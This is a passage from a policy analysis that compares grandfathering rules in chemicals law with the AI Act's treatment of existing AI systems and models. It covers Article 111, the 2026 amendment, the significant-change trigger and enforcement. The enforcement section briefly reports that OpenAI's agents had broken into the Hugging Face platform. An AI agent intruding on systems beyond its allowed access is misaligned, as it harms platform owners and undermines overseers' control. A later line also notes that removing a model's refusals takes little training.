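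The carried-over chemicals stayed on sale throughout these delays. Two EU reviews suggest how much this matters. Both began with *active substances* (the ingredients that kill or control a pest) that were already in use.

In the pesticide review, a company that wanted to keep an existing substance on the market had to submit a dossier and defend it. If nobody did so adequately, the substance was taken off the market without officials having to prove that it was harmful. Many substances left this way. Some may have been dangerous, while others were probably safe but sold too little to justify the cost of the studies. The number of withdrawals is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the review prevented. But a missing dossier did not protect a product in this review, whereas it had under the original TSCA.

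Biocides include disinfectants, wood preservatives and rat poisons. The EU is reviewing the active substances that were on its market in May 2000, and products that contain them can generally stay on sale until it reaches a decision. It has repeatedly extended the deadline for finishing the review. At the end of 2020, more than twenty years after the cut-off date, 386 applications were still in progress, according to the National Audit Office. Because products stay on sale during the review, a company whose substance might fail has little reason to hurry, and delays by officials do not cause shortages of products such as disinfectant.

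The two reviews differ in other ways, including the range of products they cover, so the treatment of undecided cases cannot explain the whole difference between them. Brexit provided a closer comparison because it changed the rule for the same group of biocides. Companies with applications in the EU review had to resubmit them to HSE to stay on the British market. They resubmitted 297 of 386, and the other 89, or 23%, dropped out of the British review without HSE having to assess them. HSE had not found any major gaps in the choice of products, and Britain issued permits for critical uses where losing a product caused problems.

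Progress was much slower once the next step depended on HSE. HSE acknowledged that it could not keep up with the EU's review, and 16 biocidal substances due for renewal in 2021–22 had their approvals extended.

British pesticide deadlines also moved. Approvals have expiry dates, so a substance should leave the market unless its approval is renewed. HSE did not have enough staff to run the renewals, and Defra added three years to every approval due to expire before 2024. The EU meanwhile continued its assessments and refused to renew some approvals on safety grounds. HSE asked for six urgent reviews, five of them in response to EU findings.

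### Who is late, and what happens to the product

In these cases, the outcome depended largely on who had failed to act and whether the product could stay on sale in the meantime.

| What was late or missing | What happened to the product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A company's registration under EU REACH | It had to leave the market | The deadlines held |
| An adequate dossier in the EU pesticide review | It left the market | Many substances disappeared |
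| The EU's decision on a biocide | It generally stayed on sale | The EU repeatedly extended the review |
| The EPA's evaluation of an existing chemical | It stayed on sale | The EPA missed many deadlines |
| Britain's new registration model | It stayed on sale | Three sets of data deadlines passed or moved |

A company has a strong reason to act on time if missing the deadline means taking its product off the market. If the product can stay, delay mainly harms the people exposed to it, who often do not know that a deadline has passed.

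In Britain, though, the threat of removal was not enough to hold the deadline. UK REACH contains the same ban on unregistered chemicals as the EU law, but the severity of that penalty gave the government a reason to move the date. Enforcing the ban in October 2026 would have forced companies to buy data under rules that ministers had promised to replace, or stop selling chemicals that other industries needed.

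The EU avoided this partly because companies knew early on what they had to submit. It also dealt with hardship case by case, making allowances for companies still waiting for test results but requiring everyone else to register on time. Britain extended the deadline for every company, whether or not it needed more time.

British deadlines are also easier to change. A minister can amend them through regulations that Parliament approves or rejects as a whole, while changing the dates in REACH would have required a new EU law. Requiring a new law makes postponement harder but doesn't rule it out. In July 2026 the EU passed one to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

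## How the EU AI Act treats systems and models already on the market

A July 2026 law delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties and, by changing Article 111, increased the number of systems that may never have to meet them. Article 111 sets out what the Act requires of existing products, which it treats in five different ways. The Act's bans apply whatever a product's age. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current wording of Article 111.

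| Existing product | On the market before | Must comply by | Type of rule | Closest chemical scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No date, unless the design changes significantly | Exemption with a change trigger | Original TSCA |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2030 | Exemption with a sunset date | UK REACH |
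| Components of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | Exemption with a sunset date | UK REACH |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Phase-in with one stage | EU REACH |
| Generators of synthetic content (marking duty only) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Phase-in with one stage | EU REACH |
| Systems used for banned practices | Any date | The day the ban starts | No transition | The PCB ban in TSCA |

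The Act makes no comparison with chemicals, so the last column is an inference from how each rule works.

### High-risk systems

For most existing high-risk systems, the Act applies only if the design changes significantly after a cut-off date, which is the day the duties for that type of system begin. That date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI components of goods that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

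Suppose a company launches a credit-scoring program in June 2027. A competitor that launches a similar program in 2028 must check its data for bias and draw up technical documentation, but the first company can keep selling its program indefinitely without doing either, as long as the design stays the same. The exemption covers everyone the Act calls an operator, including deployers, so a bank that uses the older program also has no high-risk duties.

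This is close to the original TSCA. The AI Act is stricter in one respect, because its change trigger applies to every exempt system. Under TSCA, the notice of significant new uses applied only to chemicals for which the EPA had issued a rule. But the EPA could order tests on an existing chemical if it made the required findings, and Article 111 gives authorities no similar way to end the exemption of an unchanged system that they suspect is dangerous.

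High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change. This covers a program that helps a welfare office decide who receives a benefit, but not one that helps a private bank choose its borrowers. Because the rule depends on the intended user, it could treat the same software differently for different buyers. A company that sells one CV-ranking program to ministries and private employers will have to make it compliant for the ministries. The company may then find it cheaper to sell everyone the compliant version, though Article 111 does not require that.

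AI components of certain large EU databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the AI Act if they were in service before 2 August 2027. One of these databases is the Visa Information System, which holds data on visa applicants. Officials who evaluate such a database under its founding law must already take the Act's requirements into account.

Both rules resemble UK REACH, under which companies can sell carried-over chemicals without full data until a fixed date. Britain has moved that date three times. The 2030 deadlines could come under similar pressure, since member states help make EU law and their agencies would have to pay for the upgrades. There is no sign of this so far, and lawmakers left both dates unchanged in 2026 when they postponed much of the rest of the Act.

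### Models, generators and banned practices

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance. As under REACH, new products had to comply first, and all older ones must eventually comply too. But the AI Act gives all older models the same two years, however capable or widely used they are, whereas REACH set deadlines for existing substances according to volume and hazard.

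The marking duty had a much shorter phase-in. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The provider of an image generator launched in 2024 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while the provider of one launched on 3 August 2026 had to comply from the first day. *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025) reports that the Commission had proposed giving providers of older systems until 2 February 2027. Lawmakers cut that grace period from six months to four.

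Four months is very short compared with the deadlines in chemicals law, which gave companies up to eleven years. The difference probably reflects the work involved. A provider that runs an image generator on its own servers can add a watermark for all its users at once, whereas many chemical companies had to commission animal studies.

The grace period covered only this duty, and only providers. 高 (2026) cites the law firm Morgan Lewis on this point in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Organisations that publish deepfakes, for instance, have had to label them since 2 August 2026, even if they made them with older software.

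The AI Act's bans have no grace period for products already on the market. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent. It can apply to an ordinary image generator as well as to an app built to make such images. If users can foreseeably and repeatedly get these images from a generator, its provider needs reasonable safeguards to prevent this, regardless of when the generator launched.

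Congress treated PCBs similarly in TSCA. This approach works for a few narrowly defined dangers that lawmakers already recognise, but they cannot use it to find out which other existing products are dangerous.

### How the amendment enlarged the exemption

Article 111 originally exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act*, a law firm's analysis of that version, gives this one date for all high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the article, replacing the fixed date with a reference to the date on which the high-risk duties begin. It also postponed those duties, which gave companies more time both to prepare and to launch systems that would be exempt.

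| | Sensitive uses (Annex III) | Components of regulated products (Annex I) |
|---|---|---|
| Original start of duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New start of duties | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay to the duties | 16 months | 12 months |
| Original cut-off date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| New cut-off date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Shift in the cut-off date | 16 months | 24 months |

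For AI components of regulated products, the amendment delayed the cut-off date by twice as long as it delayed the high-risk duties. Under the original text, those duties would have started a year after the cut-off date, so a company that launched a surgical robot in January 2027 would have had about seven months before it had to comply with them. Under the amended text, the robot's AI is exempt unless its design changes significantly.

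How much the exempt group grows depends on how many systems companies launch in the extra months and how long they keep selling them, because later copies of an exempt system are exempt too.

The new wording could enlarge the exemption again, because any further postponement of the duties will automatically push back the cut-off date unless lawmakers also rewrite Article 111. The old version named a calendar date, so lawmakers could have postponed the duties without changing the exemption.

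### The argument over the loophole

In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave the example of a hiring system launched before December 2027, which she said "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole" and "a weak spot". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected a large share of the high-risk systems launched before that date never to have to comply. All three spoke before negotiators agreed on the final text, which kept the exemption and the later date.

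EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine digital-rights and human-rights groups, adds that the delay rewards companies for launching before the deadline. It also lengthens the period in which people are exposed to systems without the full safeguards. (The paper puts the delay for sensitive uses at 15 months, but the dates are 16 months apart.)

The law firm Hogan Lovells, whose clients include companies that the Act regulates, had also objected to the original version, using the word "loophole". It pointed out that EU product-safety laws generally set a later date by which non-compliant products must leave the market, while the AI Act sets none for most older high-risk systems. It asked whether this gave older systems an unfair advantage. For general-purpose models, the launch date affects only when the duties apply, not whether they do, and the firm found this difference hard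 to explain.

According to the recitals, the delay was needed because standards and national authorities were late and the system for assessing products was not ready. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高.

The new recitals on the exemption repeat the original preamble's point about time to adapt and add that companies need clarity about which systems it covers. A company can be sure that it will not have to recertify a system it has already launched as long as the design stays the same.

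EDRi replies that the EU should have dealt with late standards by issuing guidance and giving the authorities more staff. It also doubts that the delay creates legal certainty, because companies still have to prepare for the same rules. This may be too dismissive of the delay, because although guidance would have helped, a company that needs an outside assessment cannot get one if no assessor is ready.

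The reasons for delaying the duties do not explain why the cut-off date had to move. Lawmakers could have kept it at 2 August 2026 and required systems launched after that date to comply once the duties began. The original Act took this approach for components of regulated products, and Article 111 has a similar rule for general-purpose models. A company that launches a hiring system in 2027 has a weak claim to have relied on the old rules, because the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

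A defender of the amendment could argue that a company launching a system in 2027 does not know exactly what the standards will require and might have to rebuild the system a year later at considerable expense. This is a good reason to give such companies extra time once the standards appear, as the Act does for older general-purpose models, but it does not justify an exemption that could last as long as the product.

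The critics may still overestimate how many systems will stay exempt. Hogan Lovells acknowledged that rapid technical progress could make older systems obsolete or force changes that end their exemption. But it thought most older systems were designed for specific purposes and might not change much.

### Other laws and the public database

An exempt system still has to comply with other laws. The amended AI Act confirms that EU data protection law continues to apply in full. An employer that uses an exempt program to rank job applicants must therefore handle their personal data lawfully, and equality law still forbids the employer from discriminating against them. AI in a medical device remains subject to the law on medical devices.

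These laws have gaps, and EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act partly to fill them. According to the recitals, the Act complements existing product laws by addressing risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. The Commission gives the example of hiring, where people often cannot find out why a system reached its decision and so may struggle to tell whether it treated them unfairly. Caroli described a chatbot in a doll that tells a child to do something harmful. She said that if AI in toys were left to toy-safety law, and that law had no rules on AI, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable.

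Data protection law sometimes requires an organisation to assess the effects of using personal data, and this assessment is probably the closest thing to a dossier that an exempt system will have. EDRi warns that these assessments tend to focus on data security. They can miss harms from the system's design or from data that isn't personal.

Defra's claim that its latest extension left no regulatory gap had the same weakness, because other laws help most with dangers someone already knows about and do less to make companies look for unknown ones.

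Exempt systems do not have to be registered in the EU's public database either. Registration is a duty under the Act, and under Article 111 the Act applies to these systems' operators only after a significant design change. The duty to report serious incidents also appears not to apply before such a change.

This creates an odd difference between old and new systems. A company that launches a recruitment tool in 2028 must enter it in the database even if it concludes that the tool poses no significant risk. A competitor that has been selling a high-risk recruitment tool since 2026 does not have to register it.

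The entry for the newer tool will also contain less information than the Act first required. According to EDRi, providers no longer have to name the member states where such a tool is on the market or give their reasons for considering it low-risk. The Commission had proposed abolishing these entries, but the proposal was dropped during the negotiations.

The AI Act is weaker on this point than any of the chemical schemes, which gave officials a list of existing products to start from. Authorities have no equivalent list of exempt AI systems, so they may learn about one only from a complaint, a news report or an investigation under another law.

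The amended Act lets equality bodies obtain documents that companies have created under the Act, through the market surveillance authority. But if a system is exempt, the company may never have created any.

The rules for general-purpose models partly make up for this exemption. If an exempt hiring tool runs on a general-purpose model, the model's provider must meet its own duties by August 2027 at the latest. But those duties concern the model in general, so meeting them does not show how accurately the hiring tool ranks nurses or accountants.

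### Older models with missing records

By August 2027, providers of older general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, the large-scale dangers such models may pose. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* confirms that the August 2027 deadline covers the training summary, for which the AI Office has issued a template.

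This can be difficult for a company that trained its model years ago. It may not have recorded which websites it copied or whether their owners had objected. Even if it does know, it cannot simply delete a book from the finished model.

In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) made allowances for older models. Providers do not have to retrain these models or make them "unlearn" material if this is impossible for actions already taken, if some information about the training data is missing, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each case in its copyright policy and its training summary. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the guidelines with an earlier draft, which acknowledged the difficulties of older models but did not spell out this concession.

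The concession is easier to defend than the reduced data requirements that REACH allows for some existing chemicals in the lowest tonnage band. A laboratory can test an old chemical at any time, so the main obstacle to supplying a missing toxicity study is money. However, a developer that never kept a record of its training data may be unable to reconstruct one.

The third ground is the most open to abuse, because the provider is the first to judge whether a burden is disproportionate. Some REACH dossiers contained inadequate waivers, and a training summary could similarly look complete while giving poor excuses for missing information. The Commission would find out only by asking for evidence.

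The guidelines make no such allowance for safety. A provider that still has a copy of an old model can test it for dangerous capabilities without knowing everything about its training data, so the provider of an advanced older model must still assess its risks even if records are missing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks and have a model recalled. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

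These powers have a limited effect on older models for now. A provider that launched a model in 2024 has until August 2027 to publish its training summary, so the Commission presumably cannot fine it for a missing summary before then. The Commission can already fine a provider for the same omission if it launched its model in September 2025.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The recipients included some that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how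 they prevent theft of their models and monitor their use. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and fine the company if it still does not reply.

The Commission has since taken a firmer public position. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

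On paper, the Commission has a stronger enforcement power than ECHA, which cannot revoke a company's registration for ignoring a decision. But a general-purpose model with a missing or poor training summary stays on the market until the Commission acts, whereas a chemical company that missed its REACH deadline lost the right to sell. If the chemical record is a guide, providers of older models will have less reason to meet the 2027 deadline than chemical companies had to meet theirs.

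Enforcement will depend heavily on staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a tenth the size of HSE's chemicals division in 2022. The comparison is rough, because the EU has far fewer developers of advanced models to supervise than Britain has chemical companies. The 2026 amendment requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but its budget is decided separately.

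The amendment also gave the AI Office new powers over the AI systems it supervises. Its officials can inspect premises, copy records and order a company to keep documents. They can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Because these powers enforce the Act, they have little effect on exempt high-risk systems, though the AI Office can still investigate whether such a system breaks one of the Act's bans.

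### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. A model already in use therefore needs no report until it is substantially modified, much like an exempt high-risk system in the EU. But large developers must also publish a safety framework for their frontier models, and developers must report critical safety incidents. These two duties apply regardless of when a model was launched, so older models receive some scrutiny even if they never change. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian law.

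South Korea delayed the penalties instead. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The EU did something similar for newer general-purpose models, giving providers duties a year before the Commission could enforce them. Under this approach, the law covers a company's products from the start, but the company risks little by complying late. During that year, many AI companies in the EU published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none.

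## When a change makes an old product new

An exemption for existing products covers a product only while the law counts it as the same product. In chemicals law, that depends mainly on composition, which rarely changes. Software companies may alter their products every few weeks, so how long an AI system stays exempt under the AI Act depends largely on which alterations end the exemption.

### The same substance in a different use

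TSCA defines a chemical by its molecular identity, while REACH defines it by its composition. Under REACH, a substance that is at least 80% one constituent is normally named after that constituent. Under both laws, a listed substance counted as existing regardless of who made it, how much they made or what it was used for.

Suppose a factory used a few tonnes of a solvent to clean machine parts in 1976, and twenty years later another company put the same solvent into a household paint stripper. The solvent would still have counted as an existing chemical, even though thousands of people were now breathing its vapour at home.

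The EPA took the same approach to particle size. In 2008 it decided that a nanoscale version of a listed chemical counts as an existing chemical if it has the same molecular identity, even though very small particles can behave differently in the body. The EU also treats nanoforms as forms of the same substance, but since 2020 it has required companies to supply data specific to them.

Composition is a practical test because a laboratory can check it and a company can usually tell whether its product is exempt. But it provides little information about exposure, which depends on how much of the substance people use and how they use it. Both laws therefore needed further rules for substances whose uses or volumes changed while their composition stayed the same.

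### New uses and larger volumes

In the United States, the EPA can issue a *significant new use rule*, which names a chemical and the uses the agency considers new. Before issuing one, the EPA must consider the expected production volume and how much the use would change the type, amount and duration of people's exposure. A company must then notify the EPA at least 90 days before starting such a use, and the agency reviews the plan much as it would a new chemical.

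The EPA cannot use such a rule against a use that is already under way. In 2019, it issued one for asbestos that covered products companies no longer sold, such as vinyl floor tiles. Nobody could bring the tiles back without a review, but the rule did not restrict the uses that were still under way. These rules also apply only to the few chemicals that the EPA has singled out.

REACH requires companies to keep the dossier for every registered substance up to date, and makes them responsible for noticing when something has changed. The duty applies to new uses, new risks, moves into another tonnage band, and changes in composition or classification. At first companies only had to update "without undue delay". In 2020 the Commission set time limits, ranging from three months for a new use to twelve months for a revised safety report.

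Moving into a higher tonnage band also increases the data a company must provide. A firm that grows from a registered 90 tonnes a year to 110 must tell ECHA what further information it needs, and then supply or propose the longer animal studies that apply from 100 tonnes. No official has to suspect the substance first. The volume trigger has had some effect, since ECHA reviewed some substances after they passed 100 tonnes in 2024.

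Updating has worked less well overall. The ECHA study that Hammon describes found that some companies did not know of the duty, some lacked resources, and some were confused about what to update and when. Even if every update between 2021 and 2025 was to a different dossier, companies left about a third of all dossiers untouched for those five years. Many of those dossiers may have needed no change, so this figure is not a rate of non-compliance.

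Companies probably overlook some triggers more easily than others. A company knows its own yearly volume, but it learns of a new use only if a customer mentions it. It learns of a new risk only if somebody looks for one, and it has less reason to look if it expects that finding one will create more work.

### One unit covers the rest

For high-risk AI, the nearest equivalent to substance identity is the system's "type and model". "Model" here means a product model, as in a model of car, not the AI model inside the system. Under recital 39 of the European Union's 2026 amendment, if a company lawfully placed at least one unit on the market or put one into service before the cut-off date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without extra duties or certification, as long as the design remains unchanged.

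A manufacturer that sells one AI-assisted surgical robot in July 2028 could therefore sell thousands of identical robots in the 2030s under the same exemption. The exemption is narrower than the chemical rule in one respect, because a rival that launches its own surgical robot in 2029 gets no benefit from the first company's sale. A listed substance still counted as an existing chemical even for a company that first imported it decades after the cut-off date. But sales volume never ends the AI exemption, whereas under REACH it could end a company's right to the lighter data requirements.

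The idea of a unit suits a robot better than it suits software on a server. A recruitment company may have a single copy of its program, which hundreds of employers use through a website and which engineers alter every month. With no obvious second unit for comparison, authorities would probably have to compare the program with its own earlier versions, and they would need records of those versions.

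Recital 39 also contains two standards. The exemption continues while the design is "unchanged", but only a "significant change" triggers the full duties. A small correction to the code fits neither. Article 111 refers only to significant changes and should prevail because it is the binding text, so a minor alteration probably leaves the exemption intact.

### Significant change and substantial modification

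The AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems that have already passed a *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", such a system counts as new and needs another assessment.

The Act defines "substantial modification" but not "significant change". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

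Recital 177 treats the two terms as equivalent in substance. The law firm Hogan Lovells therefore interprets a significant change as an unplanned one that affects the system's logic, choice of algorithm or other key design decisions, though it calls the requirement "obscure". SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems* disagrees that the tests are the same. It argues that the exemption depends on the design of the original system, so companies can use the other standards as guidance but cannot apply them directly.

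There are two good reasons to doubt that the tests match exactly. An exempt system has never had an initial conformity assessment, so no official record shows which changes its provider planned. It is also hard to tell whether a change "affects compliance" when the system never had to comply. A regulator could ask whether the change would have mattered if the requirements had applied, but the Act does not provide for this.

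The other reason is that Recital 177 refers to significant changes in a system's "design or intended purpose", while Article 111 mentions only design. If a company starts selling an unmodified hiring tool for dismissal decisions, it has changed the tool's purpose but arguably not its design. A court can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to add a condition the article lacks. The company could therefore plausibly argue that its tool was still exempt.

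Official guidance has not settled any of this. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeats the rule in Article 111 without explaining what makes a change significant. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promises separate guidelines on substantial modification. These will help with exempt systems only if they explain how to apply the test to a system that nobody has assessed.

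CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, suggests that the guidelines include general criteria, such as whether a change adds risky functions or significantly alters accuracy or bias. They would also list changes that do and do not count. The paper would accept numerical thresholds too, where they are practical and do not favour one technology over another.

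### A numerical test for modified models

The Commission already uses a numerical threshold to help decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Under its July 2025 guidelines, as CERRE explains, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. These changes are difficult to measure, so the guidelines use computation as an indicator. A company normally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

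If a company does not know how much computation the original training used and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of a standard amount instead. The standard amount is 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, so the thresholds are about 3.3 × 10²² and 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The test does not apply to a developer that keeps improving its own model. The guidelines treat later versions as the same model if they come from the same main training run. A developer could therefore launch a model in July 2025, improve it repeatedly and still have until August 2027 to comply. This leeway matters less than it would for high-risk systems, because the deadline for older models is fixed.

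A company can work out computation from its own records, as it can tonnage, but both are imperfect proxies. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, while a much larger training run might only teach it another language.

A company's duties also depend on how it uses a modified model. CERRE points out that a company that modifies a model purely for internal purposes should normally have no model-provider duties. This exception does not apply if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, or if the model poses systemic risks. A company that modifies a model for office use could therefore take on new duties once it relies on that model to serve customers.

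### A CV-screening tool in 2028

Suppose a company launches a tool in June 2027 that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The tool is exempt because it is a high-risk system that reached the market before 2 December 2027. It runs on a general-purpose model that the company has licensed and trained further on past applications. In 2028 the company makes four changes to the tool. Most of them resemble variants that CERRE discusses for a hiring tool that has passed its assessment. Applying those variants to an exempt tool is an inference, as are the answers in the table.

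| Change in 2028 | Significant change in design? | Substantial modification, if the tool had been assessed? | More than a third of the original computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New interface | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| New customers | No | Only if the purpose changes | No |
| Retraining on fresh data | Uncertain | Not if the provider had planned it | No |
| Different underlying model | Very likely | Very likely, unless planned | Not applicable |

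A new interface is usually cosmetic, but it could matter if it changed how recruiters supervise the tool, for example by hiding low-ranked applicants they used to see. The high-risk requirements include human oversight, so an assessed tool might then need another assessment. It is less clear whether the new interface would also be a change in "design". An employer can also alter results without any new code if the interface lets it adjust the scoring weights or lower the cut-off for the shortlist.

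Selling the same tool to more shops does not make it a new product, because recital 39 allows further sales. The answer is less clear if a hospital buys it to rank nurses, because the purpose is still recruitment but the company designed the tool for a different kind of job. CERRE thinks a move from one listed high-risk use to another is probably substantial, but finds expansion within a single listed use ambiguous. For the exempt tool, the company could also argue that it has not changed the design.

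A customer might also change the tool. In CERRE's main example, a retailer uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a function that analyses video. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of the modified system. If the original tool were exempt, the retailer's version would probably lose the exemption while other customers' versions kept it. However, neither Article 111 nor recital 39 covers this case.

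Retraining is the most uncertain of the four. The company uses the latest twelve months of applications, the same kind of data as before, but the new version may treat some groups of applicants slightly differently. If the tool had been assessed, the answer would depend on whether the provider had planned for such retraining and stayed within the limits it set. Because the exempt tool has no assessment to check, a strict regulator could treat every important shift in performance as unplanned, while a lenient one could accept the company's word that yearly retraining had always been part of the design.

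Whether a change makes an old product new could depend on the company's own records. SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies to document the design before the cut-off date, including the kinds of data, the decision thresholds and the training procedure. This is sensible advice, but authorities will then judge later changes against a description the company wrote itself. The company has a reason to describe the design broadly, and nobody has to check the description at the time.

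The retraining falls far below the threshold for modified models. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per *parameter* (an adjustable number in the model) for every *token* (a word or part of a word) in the data. If the licensed model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the original training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Retraining on a million applications of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

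Replacing the underlying model is the change most likely to end the exemption. The model does most of the reading and comparing of CVs, so choosing another one is a key design decision by almost any standard. The company would then have to bring the whole tool into compliance, including the conformity assessment. It would not become the provider of the new model, because it has not modified that model.

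Even here, the company could argue that it designed the tool to work with whatever model its supplier currently offers, so a newer version is not a change of design. If the regulator accepted this, the tool could keep its exemption while its most important component changed every year. The supplier might also replace the model on its own servers without the company doing anything. Article 111 applies when a system is "subject to" significant changes, and this wording does not specify who must make them.

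An exempt system can also become less reliable even if nobody alters it. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. If the first system's provider recalibrates it, the second may receive scores unlike those its maker tested it on, and its alarms could get worse although its design hasn't changed. Similarly, an existing chemical could end up in riskier uses without any change in the substance.

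### Would the trigger discourage safety fixes?

Suppose the company discovers in 2029 that its tool gives unfairly low scores to people who have taken career breaks. To correct this, it may have to retrain the tool on different data, which could end the exemption. If it left the fault alone, it would keep the exemption and face no consequences under the AI Act. Equality law would still give the company's customers a reason to demand the correction, but only if somebody noticed the problem.

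CERRE warns that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. Its series on the Act received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. Still, the disincentive is real, and it is stronger for exempt systems than for assessed ones. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, a manufacturer that substantially modifies a product need not repeat tests on the parts the change doesn't affect. The provider of an exempt system may have no earlier tests to reuse, so one correction could require it to assess the whole system.

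No one knows yet how often companies would leave a fault in place for this reason, because the first cut-off date is still a year away. That will depend heavily on how much the assessment costs and how long the provider expects to keep selling the old version.

The usual reply is that regulators can exclude minor fixes from the trigger. The Blue Guide already allows authorities to treat software updates that do not affect compliance as maintenance. EU guidance on older medical devices is a closer precedent because it also interprets a transitional rule that depends on significant changes. It gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes, and a flowchart for telling them apart. Under this guidance, a change is not significant if it is part of a corrective action that the national authority has assessed and accepted.

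An exclusion of this kind would work well for security patches and fixes to simple coding errors. Bias corrections are harder to exclude because they are meant to change the results. Under CERRE's proposed criteria, a significant change in bias, for better or worse, would be a sign that compliance had been affected. The Blue Guide's test depends partly on whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or increases the level of risk. A similar condition in the AI guidelines would protect the provider that fixes the scoring of career breaks, if it could show that the fix had not made the tool less fair to anyone else.

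Companies could exploit a generous exclusion by describing upgrades as fixes or by splitting a redesign into many small updates. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic review of whether several minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it accepts that this would add to companies' work. Under REACH, gradual increases in volume still count because the thresholds apply to the yearly total. An importer whose volume grows by five tonnes a year eventually reaches 100 tonnes and must submit more data. A software provider that compares each update only with the previous version may never find a substantial modification, so the review would have to compare the current system with the one on sale at the cut-off date.

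## Whether deployed AI will stay exempt for long

A change trigger matters only if a company changes its product, and companies mostly do so when they expect to gain. Economists have studied this decision since the early 1980s, mainly for power plants and cars. They found that owners keep old products longer when a law is stricter for new ones. The effect on AI should vary widely, because developers replace some AI products within about a year, while others could stay in use for a decade.

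### The cost of replacing an exempt product

Huber (1983) pointed out in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* that US law handles old and new risks by different procedures. Companies need permission to sell many new products, such as drugs and pesticides, and they pay for the tests and lose sales while they wait. For old products, an agency usually has to gather the evidence and set a standard, and the company saves money for as long as that takes.

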